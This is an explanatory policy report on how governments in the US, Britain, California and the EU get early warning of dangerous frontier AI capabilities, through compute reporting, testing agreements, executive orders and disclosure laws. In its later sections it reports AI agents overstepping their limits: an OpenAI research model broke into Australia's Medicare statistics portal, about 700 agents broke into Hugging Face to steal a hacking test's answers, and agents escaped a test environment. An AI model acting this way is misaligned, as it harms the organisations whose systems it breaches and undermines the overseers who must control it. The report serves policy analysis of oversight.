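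The US government had already gone beyond requests in June 2026, when it imposed export restrictions that stopped foreign users from reaching Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jones reports that the Department of Commerce was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions, but the episode left other countries worried that they could lose access without warning.

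AISI therefore needs the consent of both a company and that company's government, and either can withdraw it within days. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. An agreement between the British and American governments would address this more directly than another promise from the companies. It could set how long American agencies may hold a model before AISI receives it, and what AISI is told in the meantime. Training reports would make such an agreement more useful, because a company could file the first one before there was a model to withhold. The American government could object to the reports too, but it would be harder to argue that sharing a compute figure and a start date puts American computers at risk.

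## The United States: from compute reports to early access for the government

For about fifteen months, the United States required companies to report on their training runs, which Britain has never done. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

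The reports covered the training a company was running or planning, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed a similar but voluntary scheme for Britain a few months earlier. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, told officials to write an "AI Action Plan".

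### What a compute threshold can tell an official

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. The usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta released the model in July 2024, while the order was in force. It was among the strongest downloadable models at the time, but training it took well under half the compute that would have required a report.

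The order also made companies report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Chips never reach their theoretical speed, but at 40% of it, such a cluster would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. An official who heard that such a cluster was ready would know that a reportable model could be about a month away.

Compute figures are useful mainly because they are available early. They are also hard to dispute, since officials can roughly check them against a company's chips and electricity use. A high reporting threshold exempts almost every small firm. A training run ten times larger than any before it will probably produce a generally stronger model.

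Compute is a poor guide to what a model will be good at, partly because much of a model's skill now comes from reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not foresee Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and an official who knew only the size of the training run could not have foreseen it either.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given skill to a third every year. A skill that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026, far below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's skill using little compute. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more harmless models cross the threshold. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update the figure regularly, but officials can correct only for the trends they know about.

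A threshold works better for deciding which companies have to answer questions, which is how the 2023 order used it. The most important answers were the test results, but they might not have arrived in time. Anthropic obtained most of its hacking results for Mythos Preview in March 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Under the quarterly schedule, a report on January to March would have been due only after the quarter ended, so officials might have read the results at about the same time as everyone else. They would probably have known about the training run months earlier.

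### Testing by agreement

After the repeal, officials depended on what companies agreed to show them. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation, but the centre continued testing models.

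On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the institute access to their models, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a wiki. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

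Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before its public release. It leads the government's unclassified tests, which concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The title is CAISI's newest name. The agreements share a weakness with AISI's in Britain, since they place no obligations on developers that don't sign. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that AISI also studied, but CAISI finished the assessment after the model was released for anyone to download on 16 June.

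CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

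By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that CAISI's staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A company may show more to testers who don't publish, but without publication, nobody outside the government can check whether a reassuring result was justified.

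### The order of 2 June 2026

Because of Mythos Preview, the administration decided that it needed something more formal. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. Its text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

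Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to create classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model will qualify while they are still working on it. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

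If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything comparable.

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It expressly states that this part does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval. It also does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly and the developer still wants to go ahead.

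| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | More than 10^26 training operations | Hacking skill above a classified threshold |
| Who decides | The developer, by calculation | The director of the NSA |
| Earliest information | Plans, before training begins | A model under development, if the developer asks |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model |
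| Dangers covered | Several, including biological weapons and hacking | Hacking |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |

The 2026 order relies on direct tests of a model's skill, which avoids most of the problems with using compute as a measure. But a model has to exist before anyone can run a hacking benchmark on it, so officials lose the early notice that a planned training run would have given them. Ropes & Gray also notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret.

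Putting an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products is unusual. The NSA employs people who break into foreign computers, so it can probably judge a model's hacking skill better than any civilian office can. For the same reason, it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness it can exploit secret rather than have it fixed. CAISI, which holds the testing agreements, doesn't appear in this part of the order, and its parent agency has only a right to be consulted.

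### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days of access. BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry, because the rest of the order stayed much the same.

Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the order had applied then, a 14-day window would have opened on 24 March, a 30-day window on 8 March and a 90-day window on 7 January. But Anthropic's staff did not start using an early version widely until 24 February. If the government had started a 90-day review that day, partners would have had to wait until 25 May, seven weeks longer than they did and weeks after the rival GPT-5.5 came out.

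A long window therefore also delays defenders, because the partners waiting for the model are the people who would use it to make repairs. But the government's own preparations can take much longer than 30 days, and it could use those weeks to warn hospitals or power companies. The best arrangement would probably give partners access before the government finished testing, at least when the danger comes from flaws in software that those partners have to fix.

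The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer who hands over a model two days before releasing it to partners still complies with the order.

The administration first tried the new approach the same month, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to some users before others. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmarks for deciding which models needed such treatment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, so officials made the request before the benchmarks were due.

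### Can a company say no?

Formally, companies can refuse to take part without penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray adds that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, joining tends to become the expected standard of care, which puts pressure on companies that haven't joined.

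The government also has compulsory powers outside the order. It used them within two weeks of the signing, when Lutnick imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no practical way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could later extend to other laboratories.

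This did not contradict the order of 2 June. The order's disclaimer about licensing covers only what the order itself authorises, and a later section preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws. But any company that saw Anthropic lose its customers overnight would hesitate to refuse a request from the same administration. The scheme may therefore be more compulsory in practice than the 2023 reports were, and less predictable, because those reports had written terms.

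The scheme may miss firms outside the government's reach. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate before submitting a model to an American spy agency. Chinese companies, which make the best downloadable models, are unlikely to submit theirs at all. Pressure works on the American companies that officials already talk to. An official who relied on this scheme alone would therefore learn the most about models whose makers can still monitor and block their users.

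### Rules that nobody outside may read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

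The large developers had read the rules, while makers of open-source models had mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the rules. A small developer might have to change its security or launch schedule to comply, and it cannot start until it knows what the rules are.

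Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies over the secrecy in early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded quickly with 132 pages. The nonprofit gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found that they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

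There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. If a benchmark's hacking tasks became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model's score would no longer mean much. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA worries about or exploits.

Those reasons apply to the benchmarks, the only part of the framework that the order requires the agencies to classify. They apply much less to the rest, such as how long a review takes, which offices see a company's model, how officials choose trusted partners, and what they may ask for if they are worried. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing these things, but without them Congress cannot judge whether the framework needs more money or legal force, and an allied government cannot tell when to expect a warning.

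Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when benchmarks go out of date. Mythos Preview made several public hacking tests useless within weeks, and researchers reported this and built harder ones. If the same thing happened to the NSA's benchmarks, only their designers could notice.

### December 2026: weaknesses in the encryption now in use

Late in 2026 the government had to handle a capability that the new order did not obviously cover. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there.

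The weaknesses announced on 5 December were separate from the attack that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 November. That attack concerns the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect those standards. They are more urgent because they are in older methods that people still use, although the companies and the government agree that there is no immediate threat to the public.

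| Who | When they knew | How they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld | Tests of their own models |
| US government | "Promptly" afterwards, by the companies' account | Private reports from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December | Classified channels from the United States |
| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | By 3 December | A confidential briefing |
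| Everyone else | 2 December, without the companies' names or the details | An NSA advisory |

VandeHei reports that companies had been warning the NSA and CAISI since the summer, which suggests that officials had months of notice if those warnings concerned the same discoveries. Outsiders cannot confirm how much notice officials had, or whether the companies warned them promptly, because the companies are withholding "exact discovery timelines" as well as their methods.

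The first public notice was the NSA's advisory of 2 December, which urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes it as crediting AI companies with "recent discoveries" about systems in current use. Agencies in Britain and Australia and eight large technology firms supported the call, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. None of them named the algorithms affected. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, went further than the agencies and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families, was at risk.

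The advisory was so vague that it was easy to misread. It appeared two days after Anthropic published research that left the company "somewhat less confident" in two of the post-quantum standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A reader could reasonably have thought that the NSA was responding to that research, or wondered why it was recommending standards that Anthropic had just questioned. The confusion lasted until the next day, when a British official explained that the two discoveries were unrelated (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

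Even so, the companies and the government had a strong case for withholding the details. If they had named the algorithm, other researchers, including hostile ones, would have known where to look. Most organisations also don't need the name, because whichever old method is weak, they have to find where they use the old methods and replace them with the new ones.

But replacement is slow, so it matters when an organisation can start. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already understood the problem and have excellent engineers, expect to finish in the first half of 2027, up to about seven months after the announcement. An executive order earlier in 2026 had given federal agencies until 2030, and Google was aiming for 2029. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A bank that had started in the summer would have sent fewer messages that an attacker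 may one day be able to read.

A 30-day window would have done very little about a problem that takes years to repair. The window also opens only when a developer plans to release a model to partners, and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were still unreleased. Officials had an early warning because two companies chose to report the weaknesses without waiting for a launch. A company with a worse relationship with Washington might have waited.

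The government's organisation was unsettled just before the warning. In late November Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, took temporary charge of the White House cyber office while the nominee awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). In June, Axios had described a quarrel over the AI response between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, who then ran the office. With the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and the White House all involved, a company may well have struggled to work out whom to call first.

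### A test for hacking alone

Cryptography is at least closely related to hacking, so the NSA had a reason to be interested in the finding and the experts to understand it. The next surprise may be in another field. If a model suddenly became able to guide a beginner through making a biological virus, its hacking score might not change, and it would not become a covered frontier model. For this reason, the order would probably not have covered Claude Opus 4, whose biology results worried Anthropic.

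Anthropic's proposals for legislation cover four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. CAISI tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks, but a worrying result doesn't lead to a designation, an agreed period of access, or a process for choosing partners. CAISI also has much less money and influence than the NSA.

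Starting with a narrow test of hacking does have advantages. Officials can measure hacking skill more reliably than they can measure help with biological weapons, and the government needed something quickly after April. Other tests could follow as they become reliable, but the order gives no timetable for adding them.

### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by atomic scientists, proposed two changes in October. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.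 The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu accepts that another assessor would take extra time and resources. Time is harder to find than resources because the whole review lasts at most 30 days, so the centres would have to start while a model was still in development. The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government, which pays for them. A research centre might readily correct an error in a benchmark but hesitate to tell the government, its main customer, that the threshold was set at the wrong level.

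Her second proposal is for NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would be based on what an organisation does. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no hacking secrets. A regional hospital group or a small bank could see whether it qualified, and rivals could see whether officials had favoured a well-connected firm. The cryptography disclosure shows why this matters, since Cloudflare received a briefing that other companies with just as much to replace presumably did not.

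An older proposal would address the order's narrow scope. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for a government clearinghouse for reports of AI abilities that could be used for both good and harm. Any developer or outside tester who found such an ability would report it to a single coordinating office, which would pass the important reports to the agencies that could respond.

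The June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that collects and checks software flaws and helps distribute repairs. A tester who found that a model could write exploits for a particular browser could report the browser's flaws there. But the order names no office to receive reports that the model had gained this ability, or that another model had become good at designing toxins.

In the cryptography case, Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA did much of what O'Brien and colleagues had described, but without a permanent system for it. The companies found something, told an office that could assess it, and helped decide who should hear next. A permanent clearinghouse would let people with fewer connections do the same, and would make clear who is responsible for passing the news on. CAISI is the obvious candidate to run it because it already has agreements with five large developers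 and tests for more than hacking, but it would first need a permanent director and much more than $10 million a year.

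## California and the European Union: disclosure required by law

California and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose what they know about their models' dangers. Most of what California requires is public. The EU requires more detail, including the developer's own forecast of when its models will become more dangerous, and most of this detail goes only to a regulator. By contrast, American developers can decline the federal government's tests, and Britain never set up the training-run reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

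### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. The new law follows the "trust but verify" approach described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor. Companies choose their own safety practices but must publish and follow them.

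California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a company can't stay under the limit by moving compute out of pretraining. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

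A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

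A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. Developers below the revenue limit need to publish only a basic report, covering things such as the model's intended uses.

The law also covers models that a company is using but has not released. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can set a different schedule if it is reasonable. These summaries give California some information about internal use, but it may arrive late. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. If the company had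 sent a summary at the end of the calendar quarter, the state would have received it on 31 March, five weeks after wide internal use began and one week before the announcement.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. The only type of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

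The public can't obtain these incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators and the governor may receive redacted copies. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

Employees can also provide early information. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments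 narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine would be minor even for the smallest company that could face it. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

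### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable foundation models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarises the duties as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

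The Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code has 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign any of it but must still comply with the Act.

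The first deadline comes from the Act and the others from that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Complete its safety framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
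| By the day of release | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Update the Model Report, with some exceptions |
| Two to 15 days after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, depending on the harm | Send a first incident report |

The words "or of learning that it will" mean that the Commission could hear about a model before training starts, because a developer that has budgeted for a run of 10^26 operations already knows that the model will pass the threshold. This is the closest current law comes to the early notice that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted. However, such a notice contains very little information about what the model will be able to do, and these notices are becoming routine. A computing cluster just large enough to be reportable under President Biden's 2023 order would pass 10^25 operations in about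 three days.

The Model Report must contain far more, including the results of every evaluation that bears on systemic risk and an explanation of how the developer elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the test for itself. This information would have helped with Claude Opus 4, whose scores depended on choices such as counting the best of five attempts.

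An official who receives the report on release day has no advance notice of that model. A company acting in good faith can even take another 15 business days to submit the full report if it first sends its main justification for going ahead. But the report does give some warning of the next model, because it must outline how the developer intends to improve the current one over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how later models may differ in what they can do. It should also mention changes that could affect the whole field, such as a newly found scaling law that suggests a new way to make models stronger.

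### A forecast that a regulator can read

The Code's most unusual requirement is a forecast in the safety framework. Signatories divide the main dangers into risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. For each danger with tiers, they must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they can draw on surveys, combined forecasts or estimates made jointly with other developers. They must justify the estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

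Developers make such forecasts anyway to decide how many chips to buy and when to prepare safeguards. But their disclosures to outsiders are usually voluntary and general, like Anthropic's warning before Opus 4 that its next models might need stronger safeguards. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive an estimate with dates and reasons, and can ask what would change it.

If a company had a dated, written forecast on file, a regulator could also measure how far its progress differed from what it expected. The regulator could then check claims like the one companies made in 2026, that their work on encryption was going faster than expected.

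Suppose five developers each forecast four dangers, and give every one a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year. If these estimates are right on average, the danger will reach the next tier in about two of the 20 cases. If it does so in nine, the regulator has good reason to think that developers expect new abilities too late, and can bring its own plans forward. A single forecast would show much less, since something with a 10% chance does sometimes happen.

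Even with the requirement, officials would not have foreseen Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which arrived about seven months ahead of the trend. But an official who had the developer's forecast based on that trend would have known in April that the ability had arrived earlier than the developer expected, and would have had reason to distrust the forecast's other dates too.

The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. Each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts may not be comparable. A company could also give an honest range, such as six months to ten years, that is too wide to be useful. The Code calls for a review of the framework every 12 months, or earlier if the company has reason to think it is no longer adequate, so an estimate could be almost a year old when somebody needs it. The length of software tasks that models can manage has recently grown about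 eightfold a year.

The public may never see the estimates, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and just as far as this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. They can also remove commercially sensitive parts. Companies can use a sample framework from METR (2025), which has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

### What OpenAI published, and what it left out

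On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then checked OpenAI's releases against the promise. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the Midas Project alleges at least three violations of the law.

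OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance. It had published risk assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's hacking ability as critical. The missing tier for hacking may therefore be mainly a difference in labels. The objection is much stronger for loss of control, because the older framework has no assessment for it, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that same summer, so the public needed the company's judgement on this danger most.

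By mid-September the dispute consisted of a nonprofit's accusation and OpenAI's denial. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a company or test its models. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case fits that prediction, except that a nonprofit checked the company's compliance.

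A more hopeful report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the subject. Ziosi helped draft the EU's Code, one writer now works at Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

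The report's summary, published ten months after SB 53 took effect, mentions no penalty. It says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so California's early decisions about how much detail to require may affect other states.

European enforcement is newer still, since the Commission's full powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A contested case against a large company could easily take longer than the four months between August and December 2026.

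### The Medicare breach under both laws

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model had reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

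Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Once informed, the government took about two weeks to make the breach public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra.

Neither law protects an Australian agency, but the case shows what each would have required if the portal had belonged to a health agency in California or Europe.

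| | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI have had to report the breach? | Almost certainly not | Probably, though OpenAI could dispute it |
| Who would have received the report? | The Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Time allowed | 15 days from discovering the incident | 5 days from learning of the model's involvement |
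| Due date if OpenAI knew on 18 June | 3 July, if the breach counted | 23 June |
| Earliest discovery date that would make a report on 10 September punctual | 26 August | 5 September |

SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the breach only if it had injured someone, caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or involved a model deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing OpenAI or the Australian government has described comes close to meeting any of these conditions. In a larger attack that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a hacking test. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that this attack "did not meet the threshold" for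 reporting.

The Code would have treated a European breach much more strictly. Its five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and starts even if the company only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible. In its first report, OpenAI would have had to name the victim, describe the chain of events and include its recommendations for the authorities. Until it had dealt with the problem, it would have had to update the AI Office at least every four weeks, on 21 July and 18 August. It would then have had to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

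OpenAI could have argued against reporting on the grounds that a break-in that exposed no patient records was not serious. It could also have pointed out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Code commits its signatories to report serious incidents throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development. A regulator would have had a good case but could not have enforced it on 23 June, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin for another 40 days.

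Both deadlines depend on when the company finds out. If OpenAI realised only in September what its model had done in June, it could have told a European regulator on 10 September and still been on time. A reporting deadline therefore does not shorten the discovery gap unless the law also requires companies to monitor what their models do.

OpenAI itself publicly asked for such a duty on 21 August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits this description quite well, and OpenAI told Australia about it 20 days after making the request. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first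 rogue AI hacks* that Wiener draws a different lesson from the summer and thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Even a report filed on time might not have reached the victim. SB 53 lets California's officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. Reports under the Code go to European authorities. To receive such reports, Australia would have needed its own law or an agreement with the EU or California to share them.

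An early report would have been useful beyond Australia. If OpenAI had known about the breach at once and reported it by 23 June, officials would have learned that its models were breaking into real systems, and they would have learned it before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. A minor incident can be the first good evidence of a capability, which is a reason for reporting rules to cover incidents that did little harm. Such rules would also produce more reports, most of which would turn out to be unimportant.

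### Is the paperwork worth it?

Critics of disclosure laws worry that companies will produce long, uninformative documents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no specific standards for its disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law may therefore encourage companies to be vague, since a company that promises little has less to violate.

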